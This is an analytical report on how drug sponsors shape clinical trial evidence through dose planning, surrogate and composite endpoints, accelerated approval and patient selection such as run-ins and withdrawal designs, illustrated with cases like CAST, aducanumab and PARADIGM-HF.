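Dose planning has become more common, but it is unclear by how much. Deepak Bhamidipati of the Sarah Cannon Research Institute told Targeted Oncology that the share of early trial protocols with a plan for optimising the dose had risen from under 20% in 2021 to the vast majority in 2024 (*FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials*, 2025). *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials*, by his colleague Subbiah, gives a figure of 30% for what appears to be the same study of 367 phase 1 cancer trials from 2021 to 2024.

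The two figures are compatible only if the increase came very late or the 2024 trials were a small part of the sample. If each year had the same number of trials and the 2024 share was 80%, the three earlier years would have averaged only about 13%. Neither figure counts completed randomized comparisons, and a plan could mean treating a few more patients at a second dose, without randomization.

*Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* identified 491 proposed methods for early cancer trials, of which 105 still used the old approach of choosing the dose from toxicity alone.

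Recent approvals are a poor guide to how strictly FDA will apply its policy on optimizing cancer drug doses before approval, because companies chose those drugs' doses years earlier. Pink Sheet's *Premarket dose optimization precedent in oncology likely not available yet* quotes Julie Bullock, a consultant and former FDA reviewer, who tells her clients to expect this lag. She said the precedent should come from drugs still in development, whose details are usually confidential.

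## Surrogate and composite endpoints

Patients with heart disease or cancer mostly want to live longer and feel better, but a trial that waits for deaths can take years. Sponsors therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure used in place of an outcome that affects how patients feel or how long they live. For example, a trial may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks, or blood sugar instead of the complications of diabetes. Sponsors also use composite endpoints, which count a patient as soon as any one of several listed events occurs. Both make trials smaller and faster, but a drug can succeed on either without helping patients in the way they care about most.

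### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate endpoint is valid if a drug's effect on it predicts the drug's effect on the real outcome. Correlation between the two endpoints is not enough. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer than other patients, but this may be partly because they were healthier to begin with, so a drug that shrinks more tumours may not lengthen patients' lives.

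The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known criteria in 1989:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the real outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
- Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, those on the drug and those on placebo have the same outcomes.

The last criterion can be written as

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

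Judging a drug by a surrogate endpoint assumes that the drug affects the clinical outcome only through the surrogate. If a blood pressure drug also damages the kidneys, patients taking it may die more often than untreated patients with the same blood pressure, and the fall in blood pressure will then overstate the drug's benefit.

This is hard to establish, because it means showing that no difference remains, and a small trial can easily miss one. Many statisticians therefore collect trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, and calculate the trial-level R², which is the share of the variation in the drugs' effects on the outcome that is explained by their effects on the surrogate. If it is close to 1, a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome well. If it is 0.3, two drugs with the same effect on the surrogate may have very different effects on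 survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the association between survival and the usual cancer surrogates as weak to moderate.

Even a well-tested surrogate can fail for a new kind of drug. Regulators accept lower LDL cholesterol as evidence that a drug will prevent heart attacks and strokes. Pfizer's torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25% and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 72%. But in ILLUMINATE, Pfizer's trial of about 15,000 patients, the death rate was 58% higher on the drug. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, an effect that cholesterol measurements could not show.

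### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a public body, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether the drugs prevented deaths.

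The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomized only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the deaths over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
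|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. They increased deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent. In a trial that counted only extra heartbeats, the drugs would have looked clearly successful.

### What a sponsor gains

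In trials that follow patients until an event occurs, statistical power depends on the number of events. With two equal groups, a trial with 90% power needs roughly

events = 42 / (ln hazard ratio)²

Suppose a certain cancer progresses after a median of 6 months and patients live a median of 18 months. A company enrols patients all at once and gives half of them a new drug.

| Endpoint | True hazard ratio | Events needed | Patients | Follow-up |
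|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression or death | 0.70 | 330 | 500 | 11 months |
| Death, if the drug has the same relative effect | 0.70 | 330 | 500 | 33 months |
| Death, if the effect is smaller | 0.85 | 1,590 | 2,300 | 33 months |

The company finishes the trial 22 months sooner by measuring progression instead of survival. If the drug would sell for $500 million a year, those months are worth over $900 million in sales. The company also avoids the risk that the trial will find a smaller effect on survival, or none.

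The faster trial, which measures progression, provides weaker evidence about whether the drug lengthens life. If 90% of drugs that lengthen life slow progression significantly, and 40% of drugs that don't lengthen life also slow it significantly, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. That result would raise a reader's probability that the drug lengthens life from 30% to only 49%.

### Cancer drugs and longer life

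Cancer trials mostly use two surrogates, progression-free survival and the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, usually 30% or more. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a review by Shkabari and colleagues of 385 US approvals of drugs for adult cancers between 2006 and 2025.

| Primary endpoint | Approvals in 2006–2010 | Approvals in 2021–2025 |
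|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Response rate | 10% | 42.6% |

The share of approvals based on trials without a control group also rose, from 12.9% to 37.2%. Response rates suit these trials because tumours rarely shrink on their own, so shrinkage can usually be attributed to the drug. Survival is harder to interpret because nobody can tell how long the patients would have lived without the drug.

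Survival has become less common as an endpoint partly because better treatment keeps patients alive longer, so deaths take longer to accumulate. It is still the most common endpoint in trials for cancers of the digestive system, according to *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, though nearly half of those trials also used surrogates. Where survival was a primary endpoint, the median survival gain was 2.1 months.

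*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) looked at what researchers later learned about 392 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to early 2023.

| Evidence on survival | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Approved because patients lived longer | 87 (22%) |
| Approved on a surrogate, later shown to lengthen life | 38 (10%) |
| Approved on a surrogate, later tested without a significant gain | 109 (28%) |
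| Approved on a surrogate, no randomized survival results | 130 (33%) |
| Withdrawn | 28 (7%) |

Of the 147 surrogate-based approvals with later survival results, only about a quarter (38) showed a significant gain in survival. The count was generous in one respect, because it included approvals with at least one positive trial even if others had failed.

But the 109 without a significant gain may include many drugs that do lengthen life. The median hazard ratio for death in the later results was 0.78, in favour of the new drugs. A trial would need about 680 deaths for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but the typical randomized trial behind the approvals enrolled about 500 patients. Patients in the control group may also have switched to the new drug after their cancer progressed, which would narrow the difference in survival. Elbaz and colleagues' results therefore support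 the claim that companies seldom establish whether these drugs lengthen life more strongly than the claim that most of the drugs don't.

### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS crisis. This lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) credits the scheme with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says the scheme made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner.

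These are strong examples because more people would have died during a wait for better evidence. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, a three-year wait leads to 3,000 more deaths. But when drugs are used before that evidence exists, some patients will take one that doesn't help them, or harms them, and may miss a better treatment.

Naci and colleagues estimated the size of this trade-off for Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. About 179,000 of its members received cancer drugs early through accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. Early access gave them an estimated 76,000 extra years of life, or an average of about five months each. But three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and 55% of patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. The extra cost to Medicare was about $263,000 per year of life gained, ranging from $26,000 for melanoma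 to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

The estimate involves some guesswork because Medicare's public figures don't show what each patient took a drug for. The researchers inferred this from a private insurer's records. Where a drug had several possible uses, they assumed the one with a survival benefit, which makes the scheme look better than it otherwise would.

Confirmatory trials are supposed to limit the harm from mistakes, but they can take a long time. The Cancer Letter (2022) reports an FDA analysis in which the median time from accelerated approval to verified benefit was 3.1 years, with a range of six months to over 17 years. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 federal audit that found 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, of which 35 had missed their original completion date.

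The FDA can also consider a drug's benefit verified without evidence that the drug lengthens life. According to Naci and colleagues, more than half of accelerated approvals had confirmatory trials that again used a surrogate. Of the cancer uses whose benefit the FDA considered verified between 1992 and 2017, only 20% had lengthened life. Companies withdrew 22% of the cancer uses granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023 because evidence of benefit was lacking.

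Congress strengthened the rules in 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and can withdraw failed drugs faster. The agency explained how it would apply the law in draft guidance, FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024). It had not made the guidance final by May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026). In a related draft, the agency says a trial generally counts as under way if it has begun enrolling, has a realistic completion date and is making enough progress to meet it.

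These rules do not cover companies that win regular approval on a surrogate. In Elbaz and colleagues' sample, 190 of the 305 surrogate-based approvals were regular approvals. Shkabari and colleagues call granting regular approval on a surrogate problematic because it removes the company's duty to confirm that patients benefit.

Another draft, FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), partly addresses the gap. It asks companies to make survival the primary endpoint when feasible, particularly in cancers that kill quickly. Where this is impractical, it says every randomized cancer trial should still include a plan to check whether the drug shortens life, with a stated threshold for harm. The agency had seen several drugs act against tumours but shorten patients' lives because their toxicity outweighed the benefit.

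A check for harm to survival can still be weak. If a drug has no effect on survival, a trial needs about 610 deaths for a 90% chance of ruling out a 30% increase in the death rate. Reaching that number could take a decade or more in a slow-growing cancer, and the draft lets companies propose a less certain standard if they justify it. It also suggests accelerated rather than regular approval when a drug does well on a surrogate but its effect on survival remains very uncertain.

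### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, received the most disputed accelerated approval. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen tested it in two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. Both used an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning as the primary endpoint, rather than a surrogate.

Biogen stopped both trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Fuller data later showed that patients on the high dose in EMERGE declined 0.39 points (22%) less than those on placebo, while high-dose patients in ENGAGE declined slightly more than those on placebo. Biogen argued that too few ENGAGE patients had received the full high dose for long enough. None of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted to accept EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug worked.

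In June 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, using amyloid as the surrogate. It argued that aducanumab had clearly reduced amyloid in both trials, with larger reductions at higher doses, and that patients with a fatal disease had no treatment that slowed it. If removing amyloid did help, waiting for another trial would delay treatment by years, which was too long for these patients.

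Critics replied that earlier drugs had lowered amyloid without helping patients. ENGAGE itself was evidence against the surrogate, since amyloid fell but patients did no better. About a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that three advisers resigned over the decision, and that the drug initially cost $56,000 a year. A congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around inadequate clinical results.

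Later evidence gives the FDA's position some support. Lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on the same scale, in a trial of about 1,800 patients. This makes it more plausible that removing amyloid can help, but the benefit was small and came from a different drug. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 before completing its confirmatory trial, so we still don't know whether the drug works.

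### Composite endpoints

Suppose a trial of a heart drug counts a patient as having an event if they die or enter hospital. Assume for simplicity that no patient does both.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 2% | 2% |
| Admitted to hospital | 10% | 7% |
| Died or admitted | 12% | 9% |

A company can truthfully report that its drug reduced the composite endpoint "death or hospital admission" by 25% even if the drug had no effect on deaths. It could report the same reduction, from 12% to 9%, if the drug increased deaths from 2% to 3% and cut admissions from 10% to 6%.

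The company has good reasons to combine deaths and hospital admissions. A trial would need about 2,200 patients in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference in the composite, but about 14,400 in each group for the same chance of detecting a 25% reduction in deaths alone, from 2% to 1.5%. Also, if only admissions counted, a drug that killed patients before they could reach hospital would appear to reduce them.

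But the smaller trial does not show whether the drug affects the risk of death. With 44 deaths in each group of 2,200, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.66 to 1.5, so the drug might prevent a third of deaths or increase them by half. Readers can see this uncertainty only if the company reports each component separately.

Ferreira-González and colleagues (2007), in *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, reviewed 114 trials with composite endpoints. Only 68% of the trials reported complete results for the components. Almost all the composites included death, but drugs and other treatments typically reduced deaths by only 8%, compared with 33% for the least important components. Less serious events were also more common, so they tended to dominate the combined result.

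*Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (Cordoba and colleagues, 2010) examined 40 trials with composite outcomes published in 2008, 24 of them at least partly funded by industry. Only one gave a good rationale for its choice of components. In 28, the components differed in importance, and 20 of those combined death with hospital admission. In 13 trials, the definition of the composite changed between sections of the article, and in four the researchers had constructed the composite after the fact. Of the 16 trials with a significant result, 11 had abstracts that wrongly implied an effect on the most important component.

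Neither review shows that companies use composites more misleadingly than academics do. Progression-free survival is also a composite, and most of its events are usually progressions rather than deaths.

### Choosing among accepted endpoints

When a regulator accepts a surrogate endpoint, companies may use it but usually don't have to. *US FDA Finally Backs Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint For Accelerated Approval* (Mishra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA backed a new surrogate for accelerated approval in myeloma, a blood cancer. The surrogate is the amount of cancer still detectable after treatment. If it proves a poor guide to survival, the FDA will share the blame with the companies that use it. Companies' choices among several acceptable endpoints are better evidence of their own priorities.

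Companies have chosen different primary endpoints for recent lung cancer trials. BioSpace's *Ivonescimab's changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* reports that Merck made survival the only primary endpoint in two already planned trials after the FDA had given accelerated approval to a competing drug. BioNTech and Bristol Myers Squibb did the opposite, making progression-free survival the only primary endpoint in the phase 3 part of a trial. Summit Therapeutics changed progression-free survival from a secondary endpoint to a joint primary endpoint with survival.

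A trial with two primary endpoints usually splits the 5% significance level between them, which makes each harder to meet. If the first is met, the trial's rules can allow its share to be added to the second's. A company can therefore try to show early that its drug slows disease progression and keep a reasonable chance of showing longer survival later.

The FDA does not always accept a delay in progression as enough evidence to approve a drug. In an earlier trial, Summit's drug ivonescimab increased the median time before progression from 4.4 to 6.8 months, but the improvement in survival was not statistically significant. IBTimes UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug Despite 48% Reduction in Risk* (2026) reports that the FDA had warned Summit in May 2025 that it would need a statistically significant survival result. Summit applied anyway, and the FDA rejected the drug in November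 2026. The FDA also objected to the added toxicity and to the fact that 93% of the progressions and deaths in the main analysis had occurred in China.

*Endpoint Selection and Relative (Versus Absolute) Risk Reporting in Published Medication Trials* (Hochman and McCormick, 2011) examined 316 drug trials from leading medical journals. Surrogates were the primary endpoint in 45% of trials funded only by companies and in 29% of the others. The difference may arise partly because companies test more new drugs, for which it makes sense to look first for early signs of an effect.

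Surrogates also seem to make success more likely whoever funds the trial. In 324 heart disease trials reviewed by Ridker and Torres (2006) in *Reported Outcomes in Major Cardiovascular Clinical Trials*, results favored the newer treatment in 67% of trials with surrogate endpoints and 54% of those with clinical ones. If the endpoint accounted for all of that difference, switching from clinical endpoints to surrogates would raise a company's success rate by 13 percentage points. Hochman and McCormick found that companies used surrogates 16 points more often, which would then raise their overall success rate by only about 2 points. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different sets of trials, but it suggests that choosing surrogates more often explains little of the difference in success rates between company-funded and other trials.

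## Selecting the patients who enter a trial

A sponsor also decides who may take part in a trial. It can write entry criteria, look for patients with a particular gene or medical history, or give all candidates a tablet for a few weeks and randomize only some of them. FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines enrichment as using any patient characteristic to select people in whom a trial is more likely to detect the drug's effect, if it has one.

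Randomization still gives a fair comparison among the patients who enter a trial, but it is hard to know how far the result applies to other patients.

### Entry criteria

The FDA accepts many exclusions as ordinary ways to reduce random variation. A sponsor may leave out people who seem unlikely to take their tablets or tolerate the drug, or whose other illnesses make them unlikely to finish the trial. This raises statistical power, but it can lower the rate of side effects seen in the trial, because frail people and those on several medicines tend to have more of them. The FDA warns that such trials may provide too little information about elderly patients and those with several illnesses, and it doubts that unrelated illnesses make a drug's effect harder to measure.

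Heres and colleagues thought entry criteria were among the trial features that might have favoured sponsors' antipsychotics. Merck's trial of Vioxx against naproxen excluded people who needed aspirin for their hearts.

*Can Phase III Trial Results of Antidepressant Medications Be Generalized to Clinical Practice?* (Wisniewski and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect of typical entry criteria in depression. It covered 2,855 patients who had received the antidepressant citalopram in a publicly funded American trial with broad entry rules. Only 22% would have qualified for a typical phase 3 trial. Of those, 34% recovered fully, compared with 25% of the rest. There was no placebo group, so the eligible patients may have been more likely to recover on any treatment. But doctors will probably see a lower recovery rate in their own patients than in a company's trial.

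### Patients more likely to have an event

In prognostic enrichment, the sponsor enrols only people at high risk of the outcome. A heart drug that halved the risk of death would cut deaths from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group and from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk one. A trial with 90% power would need about 580 high-risk patients in each arm, or about 6,300 low-risk patients.

The relative benefit is the same, but the absolute benefit is ten times as large in the high-risk patients. If the drug causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients in both groups, it prevents five deaths for each bleed in the high-risk group. In the low-risk group, it causes two bleeds for each death it prevents. A company that tests its drug in high-risk patients and sells it mostly to low-risk patients has good evidence that the drug works, but not that the benefits outweigh the harms for most of the people who take it.

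The trials of enalapril, a heart failure drug, are a good example of testing a drug in the sickest patients first and then in healthier ones. The first survival trial enrolled only 253 very ill patients. Within six months, 44% of those on placebo had died, and enalapril reduced deaths by 40%. Later trials, with 2,000 to 4,000 patients each, tested the drug in people who were less ill and eventually in people without symptoms. The FDA notes that the relative benefit was larger in the sickest patients, so applying the first trial's figure to less ill patients would have overstated their benefit.

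Cancer patients with the worst outlook may benefit less from treatment than trial results suggest. In *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, Orcutt and colleagues (2025) used American medical records to imitate 11 important cancer trials. Patients with a good or average outlook gained about as much survival as the trials had reported. Those with the worst outlook gained much less, even though they met the main entry criteria. An analysis of medical records cannot fully correct for doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment, but the finding suggests that trials recruit unusually robust people even among those who are eligible.

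A test for harm also needs enough events, so FDA recommends enrolling patients at relatively high risk in heart-safety studies of diabetes drugs.

### Patients more likely to respond

Predictive enrichment means choosing patients in whom the drug should work better. Here the relative benefit rises as well as the absolute one.

The best examples of selecting patients come from trials of drugs aimed at a known molecule or mutation. Trastuzumab attaches to a receptor called HER2, which about a quarter of breast cancers produce in excess. In patients whose cancer was of this type and had spread, the drug lengthened median survival by about five months. The FDA estimates that a trial in all breast cancer patients would have shown a gain of less than two months, perhaps too little to justify the drug's damage to the heart.

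If only a quarter of patients can respond to a drug, the average effect in an unselected trial is a quarter as large as in a trial that enrolls only responders, and the unselected trial needs 16 times as many patients. If the other patients respond half as well, the unselected trial needs only about 2.6 times as many. The case for excluding those patients therefore depends heavily on whether they gain nothing from the drug.

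Vemurafenib, a melanoma drug, blocks a protein that is overactive in tumours with a particular BRAF mutation. In an early study, tumours shrank in 11 of 16 patients with the mutation and in none of five without it. No responses in five patients is weak evidence by itself, because the true response rate could still be up to about 50%. The biology made the case for excluding such patients much stronger. The company ran its phase 3 trial only in patients with the mutation, and the drug cut their risk of death by 63%.

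Some trials select patients by a much cruder marker, such as self-identified race. Two trials of a drug combination for heart failure, isosorbide dinitrate with hydralazine, had shown no overall benefit, but later analysis suggested that it helped Black patients. A third trial enrolled 1,050 people who identified as Black, and it succeeded. The earlier data also hinted at an effect about a third as large in white patients, but confirming it would have taken some 16,000 people. The FDA approved the combination only for patients who identified as Black, and no trial was large enough to show whether white patients would also benefit.

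A sponsor can also enrol people who have already not responded to the comparator. If an old drug helps 80% of patients and a new one 90%, an ordinary trial needs about 600 people to show the difference. A trial in people who did not respond to the old drug may need fewer than 40. If the new drug does better in such a trial, the result is useful to those patients, but the FDA stresses that it does not show the new drug is better for patients in general.

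Such a trial also has to give some patients the old drug again. When researchers randomized arthritis patients who had not responded to celecoxib, those who switched to rofecoxib improved promptly, but so did those who went back to celecoxib. Without the second group, rofecoxib would have appeared to work in patients who could not benefit from celecoxib.

### Removing people who improve on placebo

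In a placebo run-in, everyone takes placebo before randomization, usually without knowing it. The researchers then remove people who improve or who don't take their tablets. The Physicians' Health Study, a prevention trial in American doctors, used an 18-week run-in and dropped about a third of its volunteers for poor adherence. Adherence among the rest was 90% over five years. When a trial drops people for poor adherence, its estimate of the benefit will be too high for ordinary patients who forget their tablets.

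Removing people who improve on placebo should also make a drug look better. In the earlier antidepressant example, 35% of patients improve on placebo and 50% on the drug. Assuming that anyone who improves on placebo would also improve on the drug, a run-in that removed 20 of the 35 placebo responders in every 100 patients would leave 80, of whom 15 would improve on placebo and 30 on the drug. Those rates are 19% and 38%, so the drug would seem to double the chance of improvement.

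Placebo run-ins seem to achieve little in depression trials. *Association of Single-blind Placebo Run-in Periods With the Placebo Response in Randomized Clinical Trials of Antidepressants* (Scott and colleagues, 2022) pooled 347 trials, half of which had used a run-in. Patients in those trials improved somewhat less on placebo but also less on the drug, so the difference between the two was about the same as in other trials. A week or so on placebo may be too short to identify the people who would improve over the next two months. The trials were not randomly assigned to use a run-in, so the analysis could have missed a small advantage, but there is little sign that run-ins explain companies' success with antidepressants.

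### Removing people who cannot tolerate the drug

In an active run-in, every patient takes the drug being tested. Those who leave are mainly patients who have side effects, and sometimes those who show no early response.

Suppose 1,000 people start a drug and 100 of them leave during the run-in because of side effects. Of the 900 who continue taking it, 27 have side effects later. The trial's reported rate is 3% (27 of 900), but the rate among everyone who started the drug is 12.7% (127 of 1,000), which is the relevant figure for a patient about to start it.

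The estimate of benefit is usually less distorted. If the drug prevents 5 hospital admissions per 100 people who can take it, and does nothing for the 10% who stop, it prevents 4.5 per 100 people who start. The randomized phase therefore overstates the benefit by about a tenth, while it understates the side effects by a factor of more than four.

Deaths during an active run-in are particularly hard to interpret. In two large trials of carvedilol for heart failure, some patients could not tolerate the drug during the run-in, and some of them died. Because heart failure itself kills many people and the run-in had no control group, nobody could tell whether carvedilol had contributed to the deaths. The randomized phase showed a real benefit, but it made the drug seem better tolerated than it would be in people starting treatment.

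One solution is to randomize patients before the run-in. The first CAST trial gave everyone the heart-rhythm drugs openly before randomization, so researchers couldn't tell whether the drugs had caused the early deaths. In CAST-II, which tested the related drug moricizine, they randomized patients to drug or placebo for the screening period too. By FDA's count, 19 patients died on the drug and one on placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early. An ordinary run-in would have excluded those 19 deaths from the comparison.

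### The two run-ins of PARADIGM-HF

Novartis sponsored PARADIGM-HF, which compared the company's heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan with enalapril. Patients could enter only if they had already taken a stable dose of enalapril or a similar drug for at least four weeks, and the trial excluded people known not to tolerate such drugs, according to *Anthropometric measures and adverse outcomes in heart failure with reduced ejection fraction*. All eligible patients then took enalapril, followed by sacubitril-valsartan. MDedge's *A new class of drugs for systolic heart failure* gives the number of patients at each step.

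| Stage | Patients who entered | Patients who left |
|---|---|---|
| Enalapril for 2 weeks | 10,521 | 1,102 (10.5%) |
| Sacubitril-valsartan for 4 weeks | 9,419 | 977 (10.4%) |
| Randomization | 8,442 | |

Before randomization, 2,079 people (20%) left the trial, some because of side effects. *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer and colleagues, 2014) reported that 21.8% of patients on the new drug then died of heart disease or entered hospital with heart failure, compared with 26.5% on enalapril. Slightly fewer patients stopped the new drug than stopped enalapril because of side effects (10.7% compared with 12.3%).

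The trial's discontinuation rates are a poor guide for someone starting treatment, because they exclude the roughly one in ten patients who had already left within four weeks of their first dose of sacubitril-valsartan. But the run-ins did not obviously favour either drug, since patients had to tolerate both. Patients spent longer on sacubitril-valsartan during the run-ins, but they had already taken a drug similar to enalapril for weeks before entering. Many still left during the enalapril phase, possibly because they received 20 mg a day when the entry rules had required the equivalent of only 10 mg.

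The distortion also varies between side effects. After randomization, low blood pressure caused symptoms in 14.0% of patients on the new drug, compared with 9.2% on enalapril. During the second run-in, only 2.4% of patients had low blood pressure, and about half of them left the trial. Including the patients who left would raise the 14.0% to 15 or 16%, so the run-in distorted this rate much less than the one in the example of 3% and 12.7%.

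Desai, Solomon and colleagues (2016), in *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization*, examined whether these losses had affected the estimated benefit. People with lower blood pressure, worse kidney function and more advanced disease were more likely to leave, but the new drug's superiority did not appear to depend on their absence. The usual check is to give extra weight to randomized patients who resemble those who left. This can suggest how well the drug would work in frailer people who tolerate it, but cannot show what happens to people unable to tolerate it.

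Sicker patients may tolerate sacubitril/valsartan less well. In the publicly funded LIFE trial of advanced heart failure, about one in six people had intolerable side effects during a short run-in at the lowest dose, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Tolerability of Sacubitril/Valsartan in Advanced Heart Failure* (2022). The LIFE researchers had no product to sell, so a run-in is not by itself a sign of commercial bias. Theirs also gave doctors a figure they needed for how many of these patients cannot tolerate the drug.

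### Taking the drug away from people it has helped

In a randomized withdrawal trial, all patients first take the drug. Researchers then randomize those who seem to respond to continue the drug or switch to placebo. Patients who don't respond or can't tolerate the drug leave before randomization, so the result estimates the benefit of staying on the drug for patients it has apparently helped.

A randomized withdrawal trial can establish with few patients that a drug works. A trial of nifedipine for a type of angina caused by spasms in the heart's arteries took 28 people who were already on the drug and randomly assigned them to nifedipine or placebo. Within four weeks, five of the 15 on placebo had to withdraw early, compared with none of the 13 on nifedipine. Patients on placebo can also leave as soon as their symptoms return, which spares them months of ineffective treatment.

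Johnson & Johnson tested esketamine, its nasal spray for depression that has resisted other drugs, in three short-term trials. Only one was clearly positive, with an advantage over placebo of about 4 points on a 60-point scale. The company also ran a withdrawal trial, which Daly and colleagues (2019) reported in *Efficacy of Esketamine Nasal Spray Plus Oral Antidepressant Treatment for Relapse Prevention*. It enrolled 705 people, including some who had already responded in the short-term trials. After 16 weeks of treatment, 297 had improved enough to enter the main comparison. All of them kept taking an ordinary antidepressant.

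| Patients at randomization | Relapsed on esketamine | Relapsed on placebo spray |
|---|---|---|
| In stable remission (176) | 27% | 45% |
| Improved, but not in remission (121) | 26% | 58% |

The FDA counted this as the second positive trial and approved esketamine in 2019. The agency had usually wanted two successful short-term trials for an antidepressant, and had treated withdrawal trials as evidence that a drug keeps working.

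The impressive relapse figures do not show how likely a new patient is to improve, and the short-term trials are a better guide to that. The trial also cannot easily separate relapses caused by the loss of a genuine benefit from those that may have had other causes. Esketamine often makes people feel detached from their surroundings for an hour or two, so many patients on placebo could probably tell that the real spray had stopped, and disappointment can worsen depression. Stopping a drug after months of use may also cause symptoms that look like relapse.

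Withdrawal trials resemble ordinary practice in one respect, because doctors often try a drug and continue it only if the patient improves. When improvement is quick and obvious, as with pain, the FDA considers it less important to identify responders beforehand. Patients taking a drug to prevent strokes see no such improvement, and may take it for years without knowing whether it helps them.

### When a selected sample is more informative

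*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a biased sample can be at least as good for readers as a random one of the same size.

Suppose a drug either adds 10 points to every patient's improvement or does nothing. Without it, patients' improvement is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher who wants the drug approved can predict how each of ten patients would do untreated, gives the drug to the one who would do best, and reports only that patient's result. The reader wants to approve no more than 5% of useless drugs.

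| Patient reported | Improvement required for approval | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 16 points | 5% | 26% |
| Best of ten, and the reader knows | 26 points | 5% | 45% |
| Best of ten, but the reader thinks it is random | 16 points | 40% | 95% |

A reader who knows how the patient was selected can measure the drug's effect more precisely than with a random patient. The best of ten patients would improve by about 15 points untreated, and the reader can subtract this from the result. The untreated improvement of the best patient varies from one group of ten to the next with a standard deviation of only 6 points, compared with 10 for a random patient. A reader who does not know about the selection does not subtract the 15 points, and approves 40% of useless drugs.

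The advantage holds only when the distribution makes very high values rare enough, as the normal distribution does. For a single observation, the exact condition is that −log F is log-concave, where F(x) is the probability of a value below x. (A function is log-concave if the graph of its logarithm never curves upwards.) The exponential distribution has a longer upper tail, so the best of ten patients varies more than a random patient does. With the same standard deviation and drug effect, selection would reduce the share of effective drugs approved from 13.6% to 13.1%. For the Gumbel distribution, which lies between the two, selection makes no difference.

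The other conditions are hard to meet. The reader must know how many patients the researcher chose from and how outcomes vary without treatment, and the drug must help everyone equally. The comparison is also with the same number of randomly chosen patients, and seeing all ten results would be better still. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that readers tend to be worse off when they are very unsure how much selection took place. In the laboratory test of an earlier version of the model, reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

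Run-ins are closer to another kind of selection, in which the researcher removes everyone below a fixed cutoff. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this harms even an informed reader when outcomes are normally distributed. Suppose the researcher in the example treats patients at random but discards anyone whose condition worsens. If 5% of useless drugs are still approved, the share of effective drugs approved falls from 26% to 20%. The reader loses the evidence in the number of patients discarded, which would be about half if the drug were useless but only 16% if it worked. Publishing that number would restore some of the lost evidence.

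### Telling useful selection from concealed harm

A doctor can test a melanoma for the BRAF mutation before prescribing vemurafenib, and so treat the same kind of patient that the company studied. No comparable test shows beforehand who will not tolerate sacubitril-valsartan. Each new patient has to go through the equivalent of the run-in, with its side effects, so the results from the run-in are part of the evidence on the drug.

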